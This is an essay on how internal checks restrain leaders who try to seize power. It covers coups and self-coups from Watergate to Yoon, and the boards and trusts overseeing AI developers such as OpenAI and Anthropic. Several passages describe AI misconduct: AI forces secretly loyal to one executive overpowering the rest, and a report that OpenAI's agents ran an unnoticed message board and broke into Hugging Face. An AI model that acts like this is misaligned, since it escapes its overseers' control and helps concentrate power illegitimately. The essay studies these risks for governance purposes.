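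Nixon needed only one willing official. If each of three officials has an 80% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all three refuse is 0.8^3, or about 51%. Adding more officials helps little if the leader can keep going down the list. Richardson and Ruckelshaus still achieved something by making the dismissal so conspicuous. The public was furious, the House began considering impeachment, and within three days Nixon had agreed to hand over the tapes. The new prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, had stronger protection than Cox, because Nixon agreed not to dismiss him without the support of congressional leaders. Nixon resigned in August 1974.

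In November 1973, a federal judge ruled that Cox's dismissal had been illegal because the regulation protecting him was still in force. The ruling did not reinstate Cox, whom Jaworski had already replaced.

Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978, partly in response to Watergate. Inspectors general investigate fraud, waste and abuse inside federal agencies. Since 2022, the president has had to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing one, with detailed reasons for each removal. On 24 January 2025, in the first week of Donald Trump's second term, the White House dismissed 17 of them without that notice. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* describes a two-sentence dismissal email that cited "changing priorities". The agencies then cut off the inspectors' access to devices, networks and buildings. Senators asked Trump for the notice and received no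 answer, CBS News reported.

Eight of the inspectors sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) explains her reasoning. The law required Trump to give notice and reasons but not to get anyone's consent, so he could have lawfully dismissed the same people 30 days after notifying Congress. By then the Senate had begun confirming replacements, including one who had been a senior adviser to the head of the department she would oversee. Trump also replaced three acting inspectors general, including one who had told Congress that Education Department officials were obstructing an investigation.

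Reyes postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court had decided a related case about the Federal Trade Commission. In June 2026, the Court held that Congress cannot prevent a president from dismissing the agency's commissioners at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the decision covered only those commissioners but left similar protections at dozens of other agencies in doubt. The same day, the Court upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors. As of July 2026, 18 months after their dismissal, the inspectors general had won no remedy, and the two sides were preparing to ask for a final judgment.

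A president can dismiss inspectors general without trying to seize power. Ronald Reagan dismissed all of them in 1981 and later reappointed several, and the Supreme Court's majority thinks a president must be able to remove officials to control the executive branch. But a rule that requires only notice does little to restrain the person at the top, because it delays a dismissal by a month at best. Both judges also ruled after the overseer had been removed. Nixon lost anyway because his opponents controlled Congress and were willing to act, whereas Trump's own party controlled it in 2025. If a developer promised its safety officer 30 days' notice before dismissal, the promise would offer very little protection unless someone outside leadership's control could block the dismissal during that time.

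### Emergency powers and accomplished facts

A leader can also evade a check by acting before anyone can intervene, if the action is much harder to reverse than to prevent. Emergencies make this easier because they provide a reason to act first and explain later.

Adolf Hitler became Germany's chancellor on 30 January 1933 at the head of a coalition in which Nazis held only a few posts. On 27 February, an arsonist burned down the Reichstag, the parliament building. The next day President Paul von Hindenburg signed an emergency decree suspending civil liberties, and police began arresting Communists in large numbers. Even so, the Nazis won only 43.9% of the vote in March. Hitler then asked parliament to pass the Enabling Act, which would let his cabinet make laws without parliament, even ones that departed from the constitution.

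The Enabling Act needed two thirds of parliament's 647 deputies to be present and two thirds of those present to agree. None of the 81 Communists could attend, because they were in custody, in hiding or abroad, and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats were absent, mostly for the same reasons. To prevent other parties from blocking a quorum by walking out, the Nazis changed parliament's rules to count members absent without an accepted excuse as present. Nazi stormtroopers lined the hall. The Catholic Centre Party agreed to support the act after Hitler promised to respect various rights. Its leader asked for the promise in writing but never received it.

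The act passed on 23 March by 444 votes to 94. The arrests had removed so many opponents that it would still have received 372 of 538 votes, or 69%, if the Centre's 72 deputies had voted against it. With the Centre's support, it would have reached the two thirds it needed even if every absent deputy had come and voted no. It would have failed only if smaller parties had joined the Centre in voting against it, or if the Centre had voted against it with every member of parliament present. By mid-July, the Nazi party was the only legal party in Germany.

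Alberto Fujimori won Peru's presidency in 1990, but his party held fewer than a fifth of the seats in the lower house, and Congress was resisting his economic and security plans. On the night of 5 April 1992, he announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and reorganising the courts. Soldiers and tanks were already in position around Congress, and troops detained politicians and journalists. Political scientists call this a self-coup, in which a leader who already holds office lawfully seizes extra powers.

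Peru's constitution did not allow President Alberto Fujimori to dissolve Congress as he did in 1992. Members of Congress met elsewhere, declared the presidency vacant and swore in the vice-president, Máximo San Román, as the constitution seemed to require. The army ignored him. Most Peruvians approved of the dissolution, since the country was suffering from a guerrilla war and an economic crisis and many people despised Congress. Foreign governments put more pressure on Fujimori by suspending aid. That November he held elections on his own terms for a new assembly rather than restoring the old one, and a new constitution followed in 1993.

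When Peru's constitutional court ruled that President Alberto Fujimori could not run for a third consecutive term, his supporters in Congress dismissed three of its judges. He stayed in power until a corruption scandal brought him down in 2000. The courts held him to account only after that, when the Supreme Court sentenced him in 2009 to 25 years in prison for killings and kidnappings by the security forces.

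### The decree that South Korea's parliament stopped

Yoon Suk Yeol, South Korea's president from 2022, also faced a parliament that his opponents controlled. At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, he declared martial law in a surprise television broadcast. Around half an hour later, the military issued a decree that banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's, and placed the media under military control. Police blocked the Assembly's gates, and special forces arrived by helicopter.

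South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand it. No court or minister has to agree. Members therefore hurried to the building, and some, including the 67-year-old speaker, climbed over the fence. Staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed soldiers with fire extinguishers while crowds gathered outside. At about 1 a.m., 190 members, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted to end martial law, and none voted against. The troops began to withdraw, and at about 4:30 a.m. Yoon announced that he would comply.

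The soldiers' conduct made the vote possible. Air traffic controllers at the army command responsible for Seoul did not know what the special forces' helicopters were for and delayed their entry to restricted airspace, reportedly by about 40 minutes. Kwak Jong-keun, the special forces' commander, testified that Yoon phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside, and that he did not carry out the order. Yoon denied that he meant members of parliament. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that he told reinforcements to wait on the far side of the river. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

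The checks inside Yoon's own government did much worse. Prosecutors alleged that he had prepared for martial law by sending drones into North Korea, hoping to provoke an attack that would justify it. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that an appeals court agreed that this was the purpose and sentenced him to 23 years in prison on 4 December 2026, down from 30. The defence minister and the head of military counterintelligence were among the officials who should have been able to stop such a plot, but they took part in it and were sentenced to 23 and ten years respectively.

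Yoon also had to consult his cabinet before declaring martial law. In July 2026, in the first of the martial law cases to reach it, the Supreme Court upheld his seven-year sentence for denying ministers their right to deliberate. According to KLKN-TV's *South Korea’s Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, his other offences in that case included falsifying the official proclamation to hide the lapse, later destroying it, and using presidential guards to resist arrest. Thairath Online adds that, while under investigation, he told commanders to delete call records from their secure phones.

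In February 2026, a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. It found that he had used soldiers and police to try to seize the Assembly, arrest politicians and hold unchecked power for a considerable time. Yoon maintains he only wanted to warn a hostile parliament, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026). Prosecutors have asked the appeals court for the death penalty, and the court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

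South Korea differed from Germany and Peru in several ways. The Assembly could end the emergency by itself, and it did so within three hours, while the outcome was still uncertain. In Germany, the arrests came weeks before the vote. In Peru, troops had occupied Congress before its members knew anything was happening. Yoon's forces never cut off telephones, the internet or television, so Assembly members could reach one another and millions of people could watch live. Many South Koreans also remembered the army's killing of protesters in Gwangju in 1980, which probably made soldiers and civilians quicker to recognise what was going on.

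Luck and incompetence also played a part. Michigan Public's *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026) calls the attempt poorly planned. If the helicopters had arrived 40 minutes earlier, or Yoon had acted on a night when fewer members were in Seoul, the Assembly might not have gathered the 151 votes it needed. Even after the Assembly voted to end martial law, its first attempt to impeach Yoon failed because most of his party boycotted the vote. A second attempt succeeded a week later. South Korea is good evidence that a well-designed check can work, but weak evidence that such checks usually do.

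### Why soldiers obey

Kwak and Cho had to guess what other soldiers would do. The political scientist Naunihal Singh thinks guesses like theirs decide most coups. In *Seizing Power* (2014), based partly on interviews with people involved in coups in Ghana, he argues that a coup is a coordination problem. Hardly any soldiers want to fight each other, so most try to end up on the winning side. Plotters win by convincing everyone that the coup has already succeeded.

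AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* summarises Singh's argument that a tenth of an army can defeat the rest if the rest cannot find out that they agree with one another. This is why plotters are so keen to capture radio stations, which may have little military value. Plotters also gather the senior commanders and announce that everyone present supports the coup. Some may be horrified, but each of them sees that nobody else is objecting.

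The reasoning can be written as a simple calculation. Suppose an officer loses *c* by ending up on the losing side, and *d* by taking part in something he thinks is wrong. He believes the coup will succeed with probability *q*. Joining costs him (1 − *q*)*c* + *d* on average, while staying loyal costs him *qc*. He therefore joins if

*q* > 1/2 + *d*/(2*c*).

If *c* is 10 and *d* is 4, he joins once he thinks the coup has more than a 70% chance, even though he disapproves of it. If *d* is at least as large as *c*, he never joins. A check can therefore work by strengthening people's objections or by making the attempt look likely to fail. South Korea's televised vote worked in the second way, because every soldier learned from it at the same moment that the president was losing.

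Singh's evidence also suggests that a coup leader's rank matters. In his data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, those led by the most senior officers succeeded about two thirds of the time, compared with less than a third for those led by the lowest ranks. Generals can call meetings and issue orders through normal channels, which makes it easier for them to create the impression that everyone supports the coup. An AI developer's chief executive has similar advantages over staff. Expectations can also work against the people with formal authority, as they did when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 and most employees threatened to leave.

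An AI system that its developer has trained to follow the chief executive might not have to guess. It would have no objection to overcome and no fear of losing, so neither *d* nor *q* would hold it back. Davidson points out that a minority of such systems could be enough. If 10% of a country's automated forces were secretly loyal to one person and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% would win. A rule that AI systems should stay neutral when the law is unclear could therefore help whoever moves first.

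### How often seizures of power succeed

Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, who compiled one of the most widely used lists of coups, counted 457 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. They define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other members of the state's elite to remove the sitting chief executive, and count it as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The list excludes self-coups because the chief executive is the one seizing power.

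The Cline Center at the University of Illinois uses a broader definition that includes attempts to displace another branch of government, such as a parliament. It also records conspiracies that never led to an open attempt. Its 2021 dataset lists roughly 940 events between 1945 and 2019, of which about 425 were successful coups, 335 were failed attempts and 180 were conspiracies. Counting the conspiracies as failures lowers the success rate from about 56% to 45%.

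Self-coups appear to succeed more often. The political scientists John Chin and Joseph Wright counted fewer than 50 attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945, including Yoon's, and roughly four in five succeeded. Incumbents have large advantages because they already command the army, they choose the timing, and officials can support them by continuing to do their jobs.

### The cases nobody recorded

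These numbers do not measure the chance that a check works, because leaders who expect to fail mostly do not try, and a check that deters them leaves no event to count. Suppose that 40 of 50 recorded self-coups succeeded, and that another 50 leaders considered one but gave up when their generals seemed unwilling. The success rate would be 80% among recorded attempts but only 40% among all the leaders who were tempted. Nobody knows how many leaders have been tempted. The long survival of most rich democracies could mean that checks deterred many leaders, or that few were tempted.

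The corporate cases are also selected for failure. When a finance director drops a fraudulent scheme because the auditor would object, no Senate report is written about it. Enron and Theranos are famous because their checks failed so badly, and a list of famous scandals would make any system of oversight look useless.

Some defeats of checks also go unrecorded. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, estimates that only about a third of corporate fraud is normally detected. When Andersen collapsed in 2002 because of its role at Enron, all its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine the old accounts closely. The three economists based their estimate on how much fraud came to light at these companies compared with others. Looking only at known scandals can therefore underrate checks, by missing the frauds they deter,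 or overrate them, by missing the frauds that succeed.

Case histories can help show how internal checks fail, though they cannot settle how often. Enron's directors, South Korea's ministers and America's inspectors general all had duties and formal standing, but none could stop a determined leader, because the leader could withhold information from them, ignore them or remove them.

### Where the comparison with AI developers breaks down

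Constitutions usually divide power on purpose, so a president who sends troops into parliament is plainly breaking the law. Company law, by contrast, gives most decisions to management, so steps such as moving the logs can pass as ordinary business, and colleagues have no obvious moment to resist. Employees also sign confidentiality agreements and see only their own part of the work, whereas South Koreans could watch on television as soldiers broke windows.

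On the other hand, companies operate under governments that can prosecute their leaders. Fastow and Holmes went to prison, while Fujimori governed for eight years after his self-coup. Employees can also leave for a competitor far more easily than soldiers can leave an army.

Enron and Theranos also differ from a power grab in that their leaders were hiding failure, which makes them a comforting precedent. Enron's losses eventually used up its cash, and Theranos's machines gave patients wrong results, so the truth was likely to come out even though the boards did nothing. An executive who secretly used a powerful model for political ends would be hiding something that worked. There might be no bankruptcy or angry customer to expose it, and each month of concealment could make the executive stronger.

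## Boards of directors

In most companies, only the board of directors can dismiss the chief executive. Enron's directors did not use this power in time. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned as chief executive within days. That episode is the best evidence so far of what a board can do against the leader of a frontier AI developer.

### How a board restrains a chief executive

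In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive, set the executive's pay, approve the largest decisions and can dismiss the executive if they lose confidence. The directors do not run the company themselves. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained this division of labour to a jury in 2026 as an expert witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports his view that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important part of a nonprofit board's job, and that the board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the organisation's mission.

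Directors can act only on what they know. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, directors may inspect any company record relevant to their duties. But they typically meet a few times a year and have other work, and the right to inspect records doesn't help with a project they have never heard of. Boards leave closer scrutiny to committees, such as those for auditing and executive pay, and usually keep executives off them.

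Delaware's courts also expect directors to make a good-faith effort to hear about serious risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee or regular procedure for discussing food safety, although ice cream was the company's only product. A board that never asked how its executives use unreleased models might face a similar claim, but only after harm had occurred. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that courts rarely second-guess decisions that directors make with care and without a conflict of interest.

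### What OpenAI's directors knew

In 2023, a nonprofit board controlled the company that built and sold OpenAI's models. Its directors owed their duties to the mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit humanity, and shareholders could not vote them out, so on paper the board was freer to dismiss a chief executive than almost any other.

OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Toner later said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

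McCauley testified in 2026 that the board worried about lies, complaints from senior staff, and Altman's resistance to oversight. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. The nonprofit structure depended on leadership keeping the board informed.

Most of the directors' evidence came from two of Altman's senior colleagues. Sutskever testified that he spent about a year gathering it, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to those three directors, in a disappearing email. He testified that if Altman had known about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*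 shows that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), Murati testified that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another.

This was limited evidence for such a large decision. One allegation concerned whether the model GPT-4 Turbo needed review by an internal safety board. Sutskever had Murati's account of what Altman had told her. He did not ask the colleague whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported, and he conceded in 2025 that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He still thought second-hand knowledge was useful, but as "an invitation for further investigation". The directors had a legal right to investigate further, but could hardly do so inside the company without alerting Altman.

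### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner dismissed Altman on a video call and removed Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no example. They made Murati interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening.

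By Saturday, investors and executives were pressing the directors to take Altman back. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". At one meeting, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with the mission. Her answer was defensible because the charity's purpose was to benefit humanity rather than to survive, but it was unlikely to reassure employees. Sutskever also confirmed at the trial that directors had explored merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic, according to Arise News' *Ex-OpenAI scientist says he spent year gathering evidence against Altman*.

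Talks about Altman's return broke down on Sunday. The board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as its second interim chief executive in three days. Late that night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft.

On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, the two people whose evidence had persuaded the board to fire Altman.

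Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced a deal under which Brockman would return and Altman would be chief executive again, though not yet a director. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes an account of the trial evidence that describes Nadella as "instrumental" in reinstating Altman and choosing the new board. If so, the head of OpenAI's main supplier helped pick the people who would oversee OpenAI.

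Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and Murati that September. Rosie Campbell, who worked on a team preparing for advanced AI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. At the end of 2024, OpenAI dissolved her team, which had been particularly concerned about concentrations of power.

### The review and the trial

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings but not the full report, and Altman rejoined the board the same day. The firm concluded that a breakdown in trust had led to his dismissal, not concerns about product safety or OpenAI's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. It also found that they had moved quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important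 partners or letting Altman respond.

The lawyers were independent of Altman, but they worked for a board that gained power through his return. Their summary therefore carries less weight than a report by someone neither side had appointed. Sutskever's later testimony does, however, support the summary's description of a hurried process.

Much of the other evidence comes from *Musk v. OpenAI*, formally *Musk v. Altman*. Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, accused its leaders of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. He wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the company's 2025 restructuring, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury unanimously found that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in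 court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. She said the evidence for the jury's finding was substantial enough that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune (2026).

The jury ruled only on the timing of Musk's claims. It did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*) or whether Microsoft had helped (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). It also did not decide whether the former directors were right about Altman, who called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" in his testimony. Their statements about him are sworn evidence, but they come from people with a stake in the dispute.

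### Did the board lack power, or use it badly?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI's board lacked real power. The company had protected its directors from shareholders but had given valuable financial stakes to its employees and Microsoft, and it could not operate without either. Employees could leave for Microsoft, and Microsoft could cut off the servers. Both stood to lose a great deal if OpenAI collapsed. During the crisis, investors were reconsidering a planned sale of employees' shares that eventually valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Ignoring dilution, an employee whose shares were worth $1 million at the old valuation stood to have about $2.8 million at the new one, or perhaps nothing. The chapter presents this explanation as partly speculative. But Sutskever, whose stake was later worth billions, testified that he had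 not been worried about losing it.

The other reading is that the directors had enough power and used it badly. Sutskever himself called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. The directors had no lasting replacement ready, surprised the company's most important partner and gave staff no evidence. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried's view that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted, because Altman stayed while the safety-minded directors and several leading researchers left.

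The disagreement is about whether a well-prepared dismissal would have held. If the directors had given examples, found a credible successor and spoken to Microsoft beforehand, they might have kept enough staff to survive, though they would still have depended on Microsoft's servers. They did not prepare openly because they believed Altman would defeat them if he found out. Secrecy let them reach a vote but prevented them from winning the support they needed afterwards, and any board that distrusts a popular chief executive faces the same problem.

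The letter weakened the board's position further by showing every employee what the others intended to do. Naunihal Singh argues that this kind of shared knowledge decides who wins a coup. An employee who privately agreed with the board had little reason to stay when nearly everyone else seemed about to leave.

A board that caught its chief executive attempting a power grab might do better than the 2023 directors did. They asked staff to give up a popular leader over an unexplained lack of candour, whereas proof of a plot against the state would horrify many of the same staff and bring in the police. But a board would need that proof quickly, and the 2023 directors had spent months assembling a case about ordinary management.

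### OpenAI's two boards since 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% of the company but has special shares that let it appoint every director and remove any of them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, whose states could have challenged the change, agreed not to object in exchange for commitments.

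Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security questions. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to any change that would weaken its control. The agreement is a more credible commitment than a safety framework because OpenAI cannot end it without the attorney general's consent, and disputes go to a San Francisco court. Fried expects that OpenAI may still ask to renegotiate if the structure makes it harder to sell shares to the public.

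The weakness is that the boards overlap. Nine people, including Altman, serve on both, according to a reader's summary posted beneath Paul Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026). The Foundation's power to remove the company's directors is therefore largely those nine people's power to remove themselves. For most of the first year, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was the only director who served solely on the Foundation's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required a second such director within a year. In September 2026, the Foundation appointed Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI and later evaluated AI models for the US government. If the Foundation's 11 directors decide by simple majority, he and Kolter need the support of four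 of the other nine to win a vote.

In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, says that for directors who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, points out that two of those who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. These ties do not show that either would favour Altman, but some of Enron's directors also had business ties to the company.

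### The committee that can halt a release

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs and Christiano has joined, has the strongest powers. It can order OpenAI to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if the company's own rules would allow the release. A contract is also supposed to give it an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. Altman was a member when Kolter joined in 2024 but left that September.

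The committee has used its authority. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays to two models and held up others by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. This is better evidence than written authority alone, though a product delay hurts leadership much less than losing control of the company would.

Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the company regularly gives its directors, plus any additional information it gives them about safety. This would stop management from hiding from him what it tells the board, but not from withholding information from both.

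*Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, and its members are part-time. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the public benefit corporation "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grant-making organisation. Employees could partly make up for the committee's limited resources by going to it directly. But Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, told the committee that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking to the press and say they had followed the company's working norms. If they are right about their colleagues' fear, the committee is losing the kind of informant that the 2023 board relied on.

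### Models that stay inside the company

An executive could misuse a model without releasing it, so the committee's clearest power, which is over releases, might not cover the most dangerous case. A reader made this point in a comment on Christiano's statement, arguing that most of the risk comes from training and internal use.

The agreement with California can be read more broadly, as covering models before their release, because it puts the committee in charge of reviewing safety and security practices in "model development and deployment". The chief executive's secret use of a model would also seem to be a security matter. But OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out the committee's right of approval, or explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee must approve who uses an unreleased model, or whether it can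 see the usage logs.

A release has a date, so management knows when to ask for approval and the committee knows when to expect the request. Internal use starts gradually, so it has no such date. From 12 May 2026, OpenAI's agents were using an improvised message board, and one of the company's teams noticed but did not understand what it meant. After the agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Management could not have told the committee what it did not know, and an executive deliberately hiding something would be harder to catch.

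Halting a release can widen the gap between insiders and everyone else. OpenAI withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Withholding a dangerous model is often right, but unless somebody also restricts its use inside the company, leadership keeps a capability that nobody else has. A committee meant to prevent a power grab would need authority over internal access as well as release.

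### Companies that one or two people control

At Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, directors face a more basic problem, because the people they might need to restrain can replace them. Founders usually keep this control through shares with extra votes. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, a founder with a fraction *f* of the shares has a majority when

10*f* > 1 − *f*, which is the same as *f* > 1/11.

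If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder needs just over 9% of the shares for a majority of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chair and chief executive, owned between 13% and 14% of the company in 2025, which gave him about 61% of the votes. Meta's board could lawfully dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then vote out the directors and have a new board reappoint him. The directors could resign, alert regulators or slow him down, which might matter in an emergency, but they could not keep him out for long without a court's help.

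Alphabet owns Google DeepMind. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had roughly 27% and 25% of the votes in 2025, so they can replace the board together but not individually. They stopped running the company day to day in 2019. The board can therefore dismiss a chief executive, and management can dismiss the head of Google DeepMind, unless the founders act together to prevent it. This arrangement protects reasonably well against a rogue executive but poorly against the two founders acting together.

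Directors have the least room to act independently at SpaceX, which merged with xAI in February 2026. Musk is its chief executive, and in 2025 he held about 42% of its shares and 79% of the votes. The merger will have changed these figures, but he probably kept his voting majority because he also controlled xAI. A SpaceX director who objected to how Musk used an xAI model would have to rely on persuasion, publicity or the courts.

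In May 2018, the directors of the American broadcaster CBS tried to end the Redstone family's control of the company. They voted to issue new shares that would have cut the votes held by the family's company from about 80% to below 20%. The day before, the family's company had changed CBS's bylaws to require the approval of 90% of the directors for such a step, and a judge refused to stop it from defending its control. The two sides settled that September. CBS dropped the plan and the family kept control, although the directors had expensive lawyers and had spent months on a public dispute.

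OpenAI's structure avoids this problem because Altman has no block of votes he could use to replace the directors. Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust to avoid it.

### The board against the five questions

Boards are weakest at detecting misuse. OpenAI's directors learned of Altman's alleged conduct because two of his closest colleagues, Sutskever and Murati, came forward. In a plot involving a few loyal people and an unreleased model, there might be nobody willing to do so. A board could improve its chances with its own technical staff and direct access to usage logs, which would make it less dependent on insiders reporting the chief executive.

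Independence varies more between companies than anything else in the test. Musk and Zuckerberg can replace their overseers, so their boards fail on independence. OpenAI's committee is much more independent. It has an outside chair and legal duties to the mission, and two attorneys general watch for changes to its authority. But it still depends on the company for information and resources, and most of the Foundation's other directors also serve the company.

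A board has the legal power to stop a chief executive and can sometimes do so within hours. In 2023, OpenAI's directors needed only a video call to remove Sam Altman, but their preparations took far longer. How quickly a board acts therefore depends mostly on how soon it learns that something is wrong.

The directors failed because the company would not follow them. Christiano wrote when he joined that the world should judge OpenAI "by externally verifiable behavior and results", which is sensible advice about any board, including his own. Outsiders cannot verify in advance whom staff would obey, but they could ask who can revoke the chief executive's access to the models, and whether that person has instructions to do so when the board orders it. If AI agents take over more of the work, a staff walkout will threaten a board less, but the directors will need those agents to stop taking orders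 from an executive the board has just dismissed.

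## Purpose trusts

A board can restrain a chief executive only if someone else chooses the directors. At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive has enough votes to choose them himself. Anthropic's founders also run their company, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the directors. The trust is a small group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company. How much this arrangement protects the public depends on what the trustees find out and on whether the founders can overrule them.

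### Trusts without beneficiaries

In an ordinary trust, someone gives property to trustees, who must manage it for particular people, such as the giver's grandchildren. If the trustees misuse the property, the grandchildren can sue them. A purpose trust serves a stated aim instead, so it has no beneficiaries who could sue. English judges long thought this made most such trusts void. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), a woman left money for the bishop to spend on whatever good causes he approved of, and the court struck down the trust because nobody could sue to enforce it. Charitable trusts are an exception, since the attorney general can enforce them.

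Delaware now allows purpose trusts by statute and lets their founding documents specify who may enforce them. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who advised Anthropic on the design of its trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. The agreement does not give the right to the general public, although the trustees' job is to make sure that Anthropic balances profit against the long-term benefit of humanity.

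### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists them as Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND; Kanika Bahl, Neil "Buddy" Shah and Zach Robinson, who all ran charitable organisations; and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Trustees now choose new trustees by majority vote.

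By October 2026, only Shah, the chair, remained from the original group. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists three other trustees: Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice whose appointment Anthropic (2026) had announced in January, was no longer a trustee.

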